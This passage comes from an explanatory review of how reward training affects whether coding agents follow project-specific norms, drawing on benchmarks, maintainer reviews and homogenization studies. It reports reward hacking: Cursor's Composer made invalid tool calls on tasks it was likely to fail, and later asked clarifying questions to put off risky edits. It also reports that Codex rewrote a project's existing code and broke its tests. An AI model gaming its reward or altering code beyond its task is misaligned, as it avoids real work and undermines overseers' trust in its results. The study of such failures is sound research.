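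This resembles the worry about `find_user`, where neighboring functions serve as the examples. But tuning combines several kinds of training, so the result cannot be attributed to a reward model. The three models also had at most 14 billion parameters. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested show that the loss is avoidable, at least when the local pattern is plain.

Reinforcement learning may also do less damage than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that supervised fine-tuning makes the model cover those answers and can take probability away from what it knew before. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model already produces and can change some of them without affecting the rest. An agent would therefore probably keep its knowledge of result types and could still return `Err`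 on request. It is less likely to keep the habit of returning `Err` unasked, because the reward penalizes that habit.

### Training on a fixed quality score

Robeyns and Aitchison ran an experiment that resembles part of the suspected chain, with a fixed set of rules in place of a learned reward model. They combined existing checking tools with their own into a program that looks for flaws in Python code. Among them are missing docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function), poor names, missing type annotations, empty exception handlers and handlers that catch too much. Each flaw has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical one, and the quality score is

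1 / (1 + total weight of the flaws)

The reward was 50% quality, 30% passing tests and 20% correct formatting. One low-severity flaw, which has a weight of 1, lowers an otherwise clean program's quality score from 1 to 0.5 and its total reward by 0.25. Failing five of six tests lowers the total reward by the same amount. The penalty for diverging from the starting model was weak, with β at 0.001.

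The researchers trained three small models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 200 artificial problems, along with a matched version of each without the quality score. Including the score raised quality on new problems in all three pairs, most for Qwen 2.5 3B, from 0.766 to 0.878. Correctness also rose for that model, but it barely changed for another and fell from 0.305 to 0.217 for the smallest.

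Human raters then compared pairs of solutions by the two versions of the Qwen model, shown in random order and without labels. They chose the solution by the version trained on the quality score as higher quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. In one published pair, that version adds type annotations and drops an unused import and an exception handler.

The experiment is good evidence that training on a style score changes an agent's code in ways people can see, since the matched versions differed only in the reward. It provides little evidence about minority norms. The problems did not come from real projects with their own norms, and Robeyns and Aitchison do not report giving any project context to the raters, who judged which snippet was better in general. Maintainers of a project that leaves docstrings off short functions might have judged some of those pairs the other way. The listed rules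 also don't favor raising an exception over returning `Err`, so the training would probably not have changed that choice even in a real codebase.

### Feedback from people in their own projects

A developer can also derive the reward from how users respond to the agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens of user interactions and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases the result. Each round takes about five hours.

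Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, and the changes are averages over all users.

This kind of feedback handles project norms better than a reward model that scores code without project context. A user who deletes an exception in an `Err` project is applying that project's norm, so the reward changes with the project even though the training system has no description of it. A single policy can therefore serve all users and still learn to return `Err` where the neighboring functions do, because that earns reward there.

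Suppose the reward is 1 when a user keeps the code and 0 otherwise, and that users keep code in their own project's style 90% of the time and code in the other style 60% of the time. The local style then earns 0.3 more reward on average in both kinds of project. At β = 0.1, training lowers the share of exceptions from 20% to 1% in `Err` projects and raises it from 80% to 99% in exception projects. Here training widens the difference between projects from 60 percentage points to about 98.

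This depends on the agent being able to recognize the project. In a new file with no surrounding code to copy, it can learn only which style does better on average. With nine exception users for every `Err` user, people keep exceptions 87% of the time and `Err` 63%, so the agent learns to raise exceptions. As with the reward model, a weak clue about the project helps only if it outweighs the nine-to-one odds.

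The number of minority users matters for a different reason, which is that the training signal is noisy. In theory, the best policy treats each recognizable kind of project separately, however rare it is, but Jackson and colleagues report that they need large batches to make progress at all. Suppose 1% of 10,000 relevant edits come from `Err` projects, and the agent raises exceptions in a fifth of those. That gives 20 exceptions and 80 `Err` results. If users keep 85% of the exceptions and 90% of the `Err` results, the expected difference is 5 percentage points, but its standard error is almost 9.

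Who contributes data also matters. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) reports that Augment, another maker of coding tools, trained a completion model on how programmers behaved in their editors, which improved it about as much as doubling its size would. Augment used data only from its own developers and from users who had opted in. This is right for privacy, but a company that never shares its data has no influence on what the model learns.

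Convenience is probably the hardest problem. A tired programmer in an `Err` project may keep a working exception to avoid rewriting it, and a measure of which edits persist counts this as approval. If people in `Err` projects kept both styles equally often, the reward gap there would be zero, and nothing would offset the push toward exceptions from projects that use them. Each exception they keep also becomes part of the code that the agent reads next time, which makes that code a weaker clue to the project's style. Reviewers might object later, but the training system may already have recorded the reward. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

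Training on live feedback can also cause problems unrelated to style. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a request to read a file or run a command, for instance). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. This second flaw could matter for projects with minority norms. If their users reject more edits, a reward with the same flaw would teach the agent to ask more questions there. Those users would welcome a question about error handling, but not repeated questions that let the agent avoid the work.

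Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to organizations whose "coding patterns differ from the general distribution". Such tailoring would be one remedy for the penalty on minority norms, and Cursor's interest in it suggests that the company does not expect one shared model to serve every codebase equally well.

### What developers disclose about style

Several companies have said, mostly in a sentence or two, that they reward style. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced codex-1, the model behind its coding agent Codex. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences" (PR means pull request). In the announcement, OpenAI did not specify whose preferences these were or whether the score took account of the project.

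Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) claimed that GPT-5-Codex adheres better to AGENTS.md, a file in which a project leaves instructions for coding agents, and writes high-quality code without "long instructions on style or code cleanliness". Better adherence should help a project that has written down its minority norms. But writing high-quality code without long style instructions implies a strong default style, which is convenient where it fits the project but could override unwritten norms.

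In *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), Teo, Jha and colleagues at Cognition, another maker of coding agents, describe a reward that combined tests with written criteria for code quality. They wanted to avoid verbose code and "excessive try-catch blocks", which they blame on training with tests alone. So a commercial agent has already been trained with a preference about error handling, at least as a stated aim. That preference is against catching too many exceptions and doesn't address the choice between exceptions and returned errors. Experienced engineers and open-source maintainers helped design the training tasks, so some of the criteria may well reflect particular projects.

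Cursor's report on Composer 2 mentions rewards for coding style and a KL penalty of the kind described above. According to the report, the model also began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments during training, which nobody had intended. Cursor watches for such habits and adds rewards to correct them. This works for faults that look wrong in any codebase, but an exception in an `Err` project looks like ordinary code to anyone who doesn't know the project.

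The same report offers some evidence that reinforcement learning does not always narrow what a model can do. Composer 2's average score rose during training, and so did its best score over several attempts at a task. The best score should have stalled if the model had merely settled on one familiar solution to each problem. But these scores do not measure differences in style, so they would also rise for a model that found more ways to solve a problem but reported errors by raising exceptions in all of them.

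Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method that the company added for the next version and used on coding style, among other things. The method inserts a short hint into the model's input at a point where the model could have done better, then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint. The effect on norms would depend on the hints. A hint such as "this project returns `Err`", shown next to code that returns `Err`, could teach the model to notice such code. A general rule of good style would become a default that the model applies in every project.

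These methods may now reach more people. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and Moon (2026) describes it in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* as the first model the company trained with Cursor. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the Cursor tool had become Grok Build by the end of November.

Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes the clearest public example of a reward that depends on the project. The reward penalizes needless complexity, duplicated logic, dead code and deviation from the conventions of the surrounding codebase. Cosine scores each edit inside a reconstructed copy of that codebase, so the same function can earn a different reward in a different project. Its model, Lumen Outpost, scored 5.6 points higher on Slop-Bench than the model it started from, an improvement of about 28%. That figure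 covers everything the test measures, so it is unknown how much the penalty for breaking local conventions contributed.

None of these developers reports how its model treats minority norms, and neither do Robeyns and Aitchison. Cursor may be best placed to find out, because it already records whether edits persist. It could compare how often edits persist in projects that return errors and in projects that raise exceptions, before and after a round of training.

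## Checking whether agents follow a project's norms

To find out whether training has made an agent worse at following minority norms, a developer has to measure how well the agent's finished changes follow them. Functional tests can't measure this, since both versions of `find_user` may pass. The developer also needs to know why the agent broke a norm, because an agent that never opened the contribution guide needs a different fix from one that read the guide and raised an exception anyway.

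### Scoring function and compliance separately

The functional tests should accept any working implementation, whatever its style, as in an audit of the reward model. Separate checks then test whether the code follows the project's norm.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh et al., 2026) describes SWE-CC, a benchmark of whether coding agents follow projects' written contribution rules. Each check has a precondition, which selects the work that a rule covers, and a postcondition, which tests each item selected. If the precondition selects nothing, the check records the rule as inapplicable, not as followed. For the running example, the precondition would select new functions that can fail, and the postcondition would require them to return `Err` and let no exception escape. A simple program that searches for `raise` statements would miss exceptions that come from the functions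 they call.

Most of SWE-CC's 823 checks are approximations of this sort. Django, a Python web framework, asks contributors to write the first line of a commit message in the past tense and end it with a period. The check accepts a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. On 3,661 commit messages from agents, it agreed with a human-style reading of the verb 99.6% of the time. Other checks are weaker. Two engineers reviewed 150 checks and accepted about 87%, after weighting for the number of checks per project. Most of the faults they found were in checks that applied a rule too widely.

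The auditor should grade only the agent's own work but keep a copy of the original project, because an agent can make its change look consistent by rewriting the code around it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gave agents projects whose instruction files contradicted the code. In 20 of its 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex changed the older code to fit the instructions, which broke the original tests 17 times. A check that compared the new function only with the rewritten code around it would have missed these changes.

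There are several ways to turn the results into a score. He and colleagues calculate the share of applicable norms that the agent followed in each task, then average over the T tasks:

compliance = (1/T) · Σ_i followed_i / (followed_i + broken_i)

This gives every task equal weight, no matter how many norms apply to it. They also report a much stricter measure, the share of tasks in which the code works and the agent follows every applicable norm.

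An agent's compliance rate can improve simply because the agent does less. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a one-line commit with no pull request text is subject to six rules and satisfies all of them, for a score of 100%. A fuller submission with a description and release notes is subject to 24 rules and satisfies 23, for a score of 96%. Comparisons of an agent before and after training should therefore also report how many rules applied.

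### Working changes that break norms

RepoNormBench, a benchmark that He and colleagues released in October 2026, has 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. The researchers used language models to help identify the 160 norms that apply to these tasks, about eight per task on average. They reviewed 42 of the norms and judged all of them valid.

The test of the automatic checks used 114 changes that should comply and 341 that each broke a particular norm. The checks rejected none of the compliant changes and caught 302 of the violations. The 39 violations they missed all had misleading documentation, because the checks confirm only that the documentation changed, not that it is correct.

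Three models then attempted every task once, with the task description and the project but no extra guidance:

| Result | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with working code | 60% | 45% | 31% |
| Compliance with all norms | 66% | 64% | 58% |
| Compliance with norms on behavior, interfaces and dependencies | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Compliance with norms on tests, documentation, changelogs, style and type annotations | 34% | 32% | 25% |
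| Compliance with norms that the task description left out | 52% | 50% | 43% |
| Tasks with working code and every norm followed | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Across the three models, 163 attempts produced working code, and only eight of these also passed every norm check. Agents can follow most norms and still rarely pass every check. An agent that followed each of eight norms 65% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all eight in only about 3% of tasks. The contrast between the two groups of norms is more informative. Agents usually satisfied norms about behavior while making the feature work, and most of what they left out was the work that accompanies a feature. The models were small and inexpensive, so stronger agents may do better.

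One of the failures came from Jinja, the template library. Its contribution guide requires code changes to include tests, updated documentation and an entry in the changelog, a file that lists what is new in each version. The task was to extend `groupby`, which sorts items into groups, with an option to ignore capitalization. Qwen 3.5 Flash added the option for both ordinary and asynchronous use, wrote tests for both, and updated the function's docstring, including the note on when its behavior changed. The change passed all 171 functional checks, but the model did not add a changelog entry, which the task description had not mentioned.

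The other case involves Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the tokens that language models process. Tiktoken's Rust code cannot accept surrogates, which are codes meant to be used in pairs to represent one character. The library's `encode` function catches the resulting error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment in the code explains why. DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way to encode long texts in overlapping chunks. The task description required it to preserve this recovery when a user does not ask for chunks, and it did. But its new chunking code called the Rust encoder directly, without the recovery. The change passed all 18 functional checks, even though encoding in chunks would fail on text with surrogates that the library can normally handle.

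This second omission is arguably an ordinary bug that the functional tests missed. Whether a failure counts as a functional bug or a norm violation therefore depends on how thorough the tests are. Neither case looks like a preference for a majority style, since many projects keep changelogs and DeepSeek V4 Flash kept the recovery where the task instructions required it.

### What happens when agents get the guidelines

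SWE-CC, also from October 2026, tests whether supplying the rules helps. Dang and colleagues used a language model to extract 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source Python projects, then kept the 823 that were mandatory and could be checked by a program. They took 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems from such projects. The agent had to fix the problem, commit the change, and write the text of a pull request.

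In one condition, the agent was given links to the guidelines and told to look at them before starting. In the other, it was told to read a single local file containing all the rules. Four models worked through every task in both conditions, using two agent frameworks (the software that lets a model edit files and run commands), for 8,000 runs in total.

Agents followed 57% of the applicable rules on average when they had only the addresses of the guidelines, and 66% when they had the guidelines in a local file. They fixed about 82% to 83% of the problems in either case. Having only the addresses was close to having no guidelines, since agents tried to open them in just 29% of runs and obtained any of the text in 13%. They opened the local file in 92% of runs.

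Supplying a file of project rules improved compliance more for agents that read it. In one framework, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the file every time and its compliance rose by 15.8 percentage points, while Kimi K2.5 opened it in 43% of runs and gained 1 point. Failure to read the rules is therefore part of the problem, but even the best combination of model and framework broke 29% of the applicable rules when given the file.

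The effect also depended on the type of rule. These are the averages for the framework OpenHands, and the other framework showed a similar pattern:

| Type of rule | Followed with addresses only | Followed with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages and version control | 63% | 90% |
| Pull request text and release notes | 40% | 59% |
| Tests | 71% | 75% |
| Language and framework style | 84% | 86% |
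| Disclosure and other rules on the use of AI | 21% | 31% |

Agents followed most style rules without reading them. Dang and colleagues attribute this to habits from training, which seems likely, since many style rules in Python projects ask for what most Python code already does. Persistent violations don't always reflect a majority preference, however. Agents also kept violating rules on the use of AI, which are not a minority norm here, since 11 of the 12 projects have them. Some of these rules also ask a person to certify that they have read and understood the change, which an agent working alone cannot truthfully do.

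Only 12 of the 823 rules have a close counterpart in another project, and some rules conflict. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one. But a rule can be unique to one project without contradicting common practice. An agent could easily miss a requirement to put release notes in a particular folder, but preferring the majority's style wouldn't make it resist that rule. The benchmark does not separate rules that contradict common practice from rules that add to it.

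In runs that fixed the problem, about half of the violations were in how the agent worked, such as committing without first running the tests. An audit or reward model that checks only the finished code would miss these. The tasks were all bug fixes, and 304 of the 823 rules never applied to them.

### What reviewers revise and reject

Benchmarks check norms that researchers have selected, while maintainers judge a change as a whole. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes that agents had written to their projects for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and they did not know which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so a rejection may reflect a difference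 of opinion between reviewers. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers attributed each rejection to code that didn't work properly, damage to other code or poor code quality. The last category includes departures from the project's standards, but it also includes code that is merely verbose, so the study can't be used to count broken norms. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and each agent had one attempt with no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems.

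In real pull requests, contributors can revise their code in response to review. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in early 2025. Projects merged 475 of them, 214 after further changes. Of those 214, 47.7% had bug fixes, 27.1% had refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, and 23.4% had style revisions. Some pull requests had more than one type of revision. Style revisions affected about one in ten of all merged pull requests.

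These figures are a limited measure of whether agents follow local norms, because some of the style revisions fixed faults by the general standards of the language, such as unused imports and variables or incorrectly ordered imports. An agent with a strong preference for the majority's style should make fewer of these mistakes. The revisions also include changes that contributors made without a reviewer asking, and Claude helped write some of the revisions in 41% of the revised pull requests.

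Watanabe and colleagues compared these pull requests with ones the same developers had made without Claude Code. Among merged pull requests, 45.1% of the agent's and 41.5% of the humans' needed revision, a difference that was not statistically significant. The amount of revision was also similar. But the researchers sorted only the agent's revisions by type, so their data cannot show whether agents need more style corrections than people do.

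Rejected pull requests provide even less evidence about conventions. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 unmerged pull requests from a collection of 33,596 written by agents. Of these, 228 received no meaningful response, 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed the project's automatic builds or tests. The researchers had no category for broken conventions. The closest was failure to follow a reviewer's instructions, with nine cases. Some style violations may be among the automatic failures, however, since many projects run style checkers at that stage.

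*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. It found no stated reason for 67.9% of them, and none of its categories mentions style or conventions. Among the rejected pull requests, reviewers turned down 5.5% of the human ones and 0.9% of the agents' for a poor choice of design. These percentages represent only six and five cases, and most rejections have no stated reason, so the comparison means little.

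Conventions rarely appear in these lists of rejection reasons, but agents may still break them. A reviewer who dislikes an exception in an otherwise useful change can ask for an `Err` instead, so the violation shows up in the revisions rather than in the rejections. Both studies also recorded only one main reason per rejection, so a broken norm would go unrecorded if the change had a larger fault. Maintainers do occasionally reject a change over a convention. Watanabe and colleagues describe a pull request that was closed because it bypassed the project's own mechanism for converting data into a storable form.

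### Three causes of a violation

An agent that raises an exception in an `Err` project may have done so for any of these reasons:

- It did not find the norm, perhaps because it never opened the guide or the neighboring functions.
- It found the norm but could not apply it, or did not see that it covered the new code.
- Its training had given it a preference for exceptions, which won out over the norm.

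The Tiktoken case is probably a failure to apply the rule, since DeepSeek V4 Flash preserved the recovery in one place and omitted it in another. The missing Jinja changelog entry could be a failure to find the rule or a failure to act on it. A log of the files the agent opened would help settle which, though opening a guide doesn't prove that the agent took account of every line.

If the auditor states the norm, the agent doesn't have to find it. The auditor then compares norms that match common practice with equally clear norms that oppose it. For error handling, the auditor again needs two copies of a small project with opposite norms. Both copies should have the same number of examples and the same tests, and their documents should agree with their code. The sentence stating the norm should differ only in the required behavior: "functions in this project raise an exception on failure"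 or "functions in this project return `Err` on failure".

Django's rule on commit messages would make another good pair, because most projects ask for the opposite, an imperative verb (as in "Fix the login page") and no period. Both forms are easy to write, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a difference in compliance.

Suppose that the test, over many such norms, gives these results (all invented):

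| Condition | Norm agrees with common practice | Norm opposes common practice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project left as it is | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
| Norm stated outright | 97% | 85% | 12 points |

The 36-point difference is weak evidence about its cause. An agent that ignores the project and writes in its default style will follow the common norms by luck and break the others, whether or not it would follow them if it knew about them. Stating the norm cuts violations of the opposing norms from 40% to 15%, so about 25 points come from agents not finding those norms or not recognizing them as norms. Agents still break 3% of the common norms when the norm is stated, which is roughly the rate of ordinary mistakes in applying any norm.

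Only the remaining 12 points suggest a preference for the majority's style. Even these could reflect lack of practice, because returning `Err` requires wrapper types that the agent has seen less often. To check this, the auditor can give the agent a working function that raises an exception and ask it to rewrite the function to return `Err` instead. If the agent does this reliably, lack of practice probably doesn't explain the 12 points.

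A preference may also predate the reward model. Language models learn from public code before any reinforcement learning, and if most of that code raises exceptions, the habit could start there. To attribute the preference to the reward, a developer has to run the same test on the agent before and after training, and on a second copy trained the same way but without the quality score. If the difference is 5 points in the starting agent, 6 after training on tests alone and 12 after training on tests plus the quality score, the score accounts for about 6 points. The evidence would be stronger if compliance also fell most on the norms that the reward model penalized most.

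The developer should run the test both with and without the norm stated, because an agent might follow a stated norm every time and still raise exceptions when only the neighboring code shows that the project returns `Err`. Training could also teach an agent to stop reading the project's guide if reading it never increases the reward. Comparing logs from before and after training would show whether the agent opens the guide less often.

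### What existing experiments can say about the cause

No published study includes every part of this test, but Zhu and colleagues come close to the part with stated norms. They made all the existing code contradict a chosen style, then added a written rule favoring that style. Two agents produced working code in the required style in 59 of 60 runs with the rule, 38 of 60 with a code example instead, and none with neither. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the figure from 0 to 117 of 120. With so few failures, any preference the agents had could rarely have overridden a plain instruction, at least for simple choices.

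The earlier finding that agents nearly always copy consistent local code comes from experiments in which the task description told the agent to follow existing conventions, without naming them. Contribution guides often make the same request, but it makes the agent more likely to look for conventions. Agents also relied heavily on the nearest code. When all three files for the resource they were extending used one style and the files for a similar resource used the other, they followed the nearest files in 96% of runs. An `Err` convention that is visible only in a distant part of the project might therefore have little effect, even on an agent with no preference for exceptions.

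Xu and Wu tested 16 kinds of choice, including how functions signal errors, in 40 small projects. In each project, the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Across the projects, each convention appeared sometimes in the file and sometimes in the code, so an agent's preference for one convention could not raise the overall rate of following the file. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and usually still followed the file, so it was not simply overlooking the code's convention.

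This design cancels out any preference for a convention, so it cannot measure that preference, but it does limit how large it could be on average. Even if every failure to follow the file had involved the less common convention, agents would still have followed the file in about 80% of those cases. Xu and Wu have released their run records, so someone could calculate compliance separately for the two directions. The results for money would be especially interesting because Claude Code followed the file there less than half the time. It may have been resisting a harmful rule, such as storing amounts as imprecise decimal numbers, rather than favoring a common style.

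Watanabe and colleagues attribute the style and refactoring revisions to agents training on codebases with conflicting conventions, which leaves them unable to infer a project's patterns from limited context. This explanation is plausible and resembles the suspected effect of a pooled reward model, but they did not test it. They didn't record what the agent had read, so it may have missed the norm. They also didn't compare norms that agree with common practice with norms that oppose it, and they had no versions of the agent from before and after any stage of training. Human pull requests had a similar amount of revision, so much of it may be a normal part of review.

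The later results from Zhu and colleagues are evidence against a general inability to infer local patterns, although that study used newer models and unusually clear examples. Watanabe and colleagues recommend writing the conventions in an instruction file and running style checkers before submission. These remedies could help whatever the cause, so their success would not confirm the explanation.

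## Measuring whether projects' code is becoming more alike

Compliance benchmarks grade an agent in one project at a time, so detecting homogenization requires a measure that compares projects with each other.

### Distance, drift and consistency

To measure homogenization, a researcher describes each project's style with a list of numbers, such as the average length of its function names or the share of its functions that raise exceptions on failure. The researcher then averages the distance between every pair of projects, and a fall in this average counts as homogenization.

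Projects can drift toward a particular style without becoming more alike. Suppose a share m of projects always raise exceptions and the rest always return `Err`, and the distance between two projects is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. With many projects, the average distance is about 2m(1 − m). If m rises from 10% to 50%, projects have drifted toward exceptions, but the average distance has risen from 0.18 to 0.50. If m then rises to 90%, projects have drifted further toward exceptions, and the average distance has fallen back to 0.18.

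The formula also shows that the average distance barely changes when a rare norm disappears. If only 1% of projects return `Err` and all of them switch to exceptions, the average falls by just 0.02.

Better consistency inside a project is different again, and it can push projects apart. Take one project that mostly raises exceptions and another that mostly returns `Err`:

| | Exceptions in the exception project | Exceptions in the `Err` project | Distance |
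|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| After each project tidies up its own code | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| After an agent adds exceptions to both | 90% | 50% | 0.4 |

In the last row, the projects have become more alike while the `Err` project has become less consistent. The chance that two of its functions handle failure differently has risen from 32% to 50%.

A study that compares functions only within projects can therefore miss homogenization between them. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in 50 long-lived Java and Python projects, using versions from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Functions within the Python projects did not become significantly more or less similar. Functions within the Java projects became less similar in syntax and, by one of two measures, in what they do. This is some evidence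 against the worry that AI tools fill a project with near-copies, but it is little evidence about whether projects are becoming more like each other.

Even the within-project result is uncertain. Marchezan and colleagues compared about a million functions from 2021 with roughly 100,000 new ones from each later period, and a close match is easier to find in a larger pool. All the projects had also adopted coding agents by 2026, so the study had no comparison group without them.

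### Naming styles on GitHub

Tamura and Tsugawa measured the distance between projects directly, in public repositories created between 2015 and September 2025. They calculated nine features of each repository's function names, then the same nine for its parameters and its variables, making 27. The features include average length, the share of one-character names, and the shares written in snake_case (`find_user`) and camelCase (`findUser`). Within each of six programming languages, they clipped extreme values and rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. The distance between repositories r and s is then

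d(r, s) = √( Σ_j (z_rj − z_sj)² )

where z_rj is the rescaled value of feature j in repository r. Two repositories with identical features have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is √27, or about 5.2.

The average distance was 1.389 among Python repositories created in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.115, about 20% lower, among those created in the third quarter of 2025. Distances were also lower in the latest quarters for the other five languages, but their earlier trends differed. TypeScript projects had been growing more varied for years before the trend reversed. JavaScript projects had already become more alike once before AI coding tools were common, so the arrival of those tools can't explain every change in distance.

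For repositories created in September 2025, the researchers also checked whether any commit message mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek. The repositories with such a mention made more use of whichever pattern was already common for function names in their language:

| Language | Common pattern | AI tool mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
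| Rust | snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| Java | camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| Go | camelCase | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| TypeScript | camelCase | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| JavaScript | camelCase | 84.0% | 81.0% |

This is the pattern to expect if AI tools have a separate default for each language. Such defaults would put pressure on a Python project that still uses method names like `getUser`. But the table compares different repositories, so it does not show that any project abandoned its own convention.

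Local differences also remain. Tamura and Tsugawa linked two GitHub users if both had contributed code to the same repository. In every language except Rust, repositories had more similar naming when their owners were one link apart than when they were two or three links apart. This held even among recent repositories, although the gaps narrowed in Python, Java and TypeScript. Collaborators may share habits, but they may also reuse each other's code or work on similar problems.

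The researchers do not claim that AI caused the fall in distance. A commit message can mention an AI tool because the software itself uses one, and many people use AI without mentioning it. They also collected the code well after many of the repositories were created. Only 68% of the audited repositories had their latest commit in the quarter they were created, so a difference between older and newer repositories may partly reflect their age.

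A change in the amount of code could produce a similar fall. Most of the features are proportions, and proportions vary more by chance in small samples. If half of all names have some property, the share with that property varies between repositories with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points when each has 10 names, and 5 points when each has 100. Repositories would therefore appear to converge if newer ones contained more names. Drawing the same number of names from each repository would test for this.

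In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked how coding style changed over time in 22,074 GitHub repositories that accompany research papers from 2020 to 2025. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers also had language models solve programming-contest problems, and the models tended to use more snake_case and longer function names than human contestants. GitHub code therefore moved toward the models' style, though Xu and colleagues note that some of the trends predate the models.

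This drift is not evidence that projects are becoming more alike. If every repository used snake_case either always or never, a rise in its use from 40.7% to 49.8% would slightly increase the average distance between repositories, from 0.48 to 0.50.

The contest experiment also suggests that a model keeps more of a programmer's style when it has existing code to work from. GPT-4.1's Python solutions had a word similarity to a human solution of 0.25 when the model was given only the problem, and 0.50 when it was also given the human solution to revise (identical wording would score 1). Any revision would keep some of the original wording, but the difference is another reason to expect more convergence in new projects than in established ones.

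### Syntax and approach

Code on GitHub may become more alike because projects increasingly do the same things. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, largely avoids this problem because many people publish code for the same task. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 Python submissions to 285 contests from 2019 to mid-2026 and calculated the average distance between submissions to the same contest.

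Burtch used two measures of distance. One counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in the code, with more weight on rare ones, and so captures syntax. The other uses a neural network that converts code into a list of numbers meant to represent what the code does. To check that they measure different things, Burtch wrote 25 test programs that combined five machine-learning methods with five naming schemes:

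| Test programs | Distance in syntax | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the distance in syntax began to fall from 0.78 by about 0.0017 a month, a total of about 0.07 by mid-2026. The distance in approach did not change significantly.

The code converged in its variable names, libraries and routine operations such as loading and plotting data, but not in its calls to machine-learning algorithms. Burtch suggests that people tell an AI assistant which method they want and leave the routine details to it. One such detail is the seed, an arbitrary number that makes random results repeatable. Programmers have long favored 42, a joke from a comic novel. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from roughly 42% at ChatGPT's release to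 91.9% in May 2026.

Newcomers who rely on AI do not fully explain the convergence, because submissions by people who had competed before ChatGPT also became more similar in syntax to their rivals'. Syntax was more similar in contests where a classifier identified more comments as AI-written. Approaches were slightly more similar in those contests too, and the margin of error on the main result for approach is wide enough to include a decline in diversity as fast as the one in syntax. The evidence that approaches have stayed equally diverse is therefore weaker than the evidence that syntax has converged, which is fairly good.

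Even diverse approaches would do little to reassure a project with a minority norm. Both versions of `find_user` look up a user and report failure if there is none, so a measure of approach would probably treat them as nearly the same. A programmer who asks for "a function that finds a user" also lets the assistant choose the error handling, much as Kaggle contestants let it choose the seed.

The Kaggle study and the two GitHub studies of naming agree that surface features of code, especially names, have changed since late 2022. Only the Kaggle study keeps the task constant, but a contest has no maintainers or house style. Tamura and Tsugawa cover many real repositories, but new repositories often have no settled norms to override. Xu and colleagues measure a change in the average style, which can happen whether styles become more or less varied. None of the three studies reports on error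 handling, and Burtch's breakdown puts Python keywords such as `raise` and `return` in a leftover category.

### Other possible causes

Language models can share a coding style before any reward training. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with human programmers on Python tasks from real projects. The models' styles were generally similar to each other and different from the humans'. Four of the five were base models, trained on existing text and code without instruction tuning, so a quality reward probably did not cause their shared habits. Pretraining alone could therefore give many agents the same defaults, although these four models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and newer models may differ more.

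Ordinary programming tools also make code more uniform. *Good modelling software practices* (2024) recommends Black, which reformats Python code to a fixed style, and describes how to run such tools automatically before every commit. Black doesn't rename anything, so it can't have caused the convergence in names, but linters, which check code for rule violations, can enforce naming conventions.

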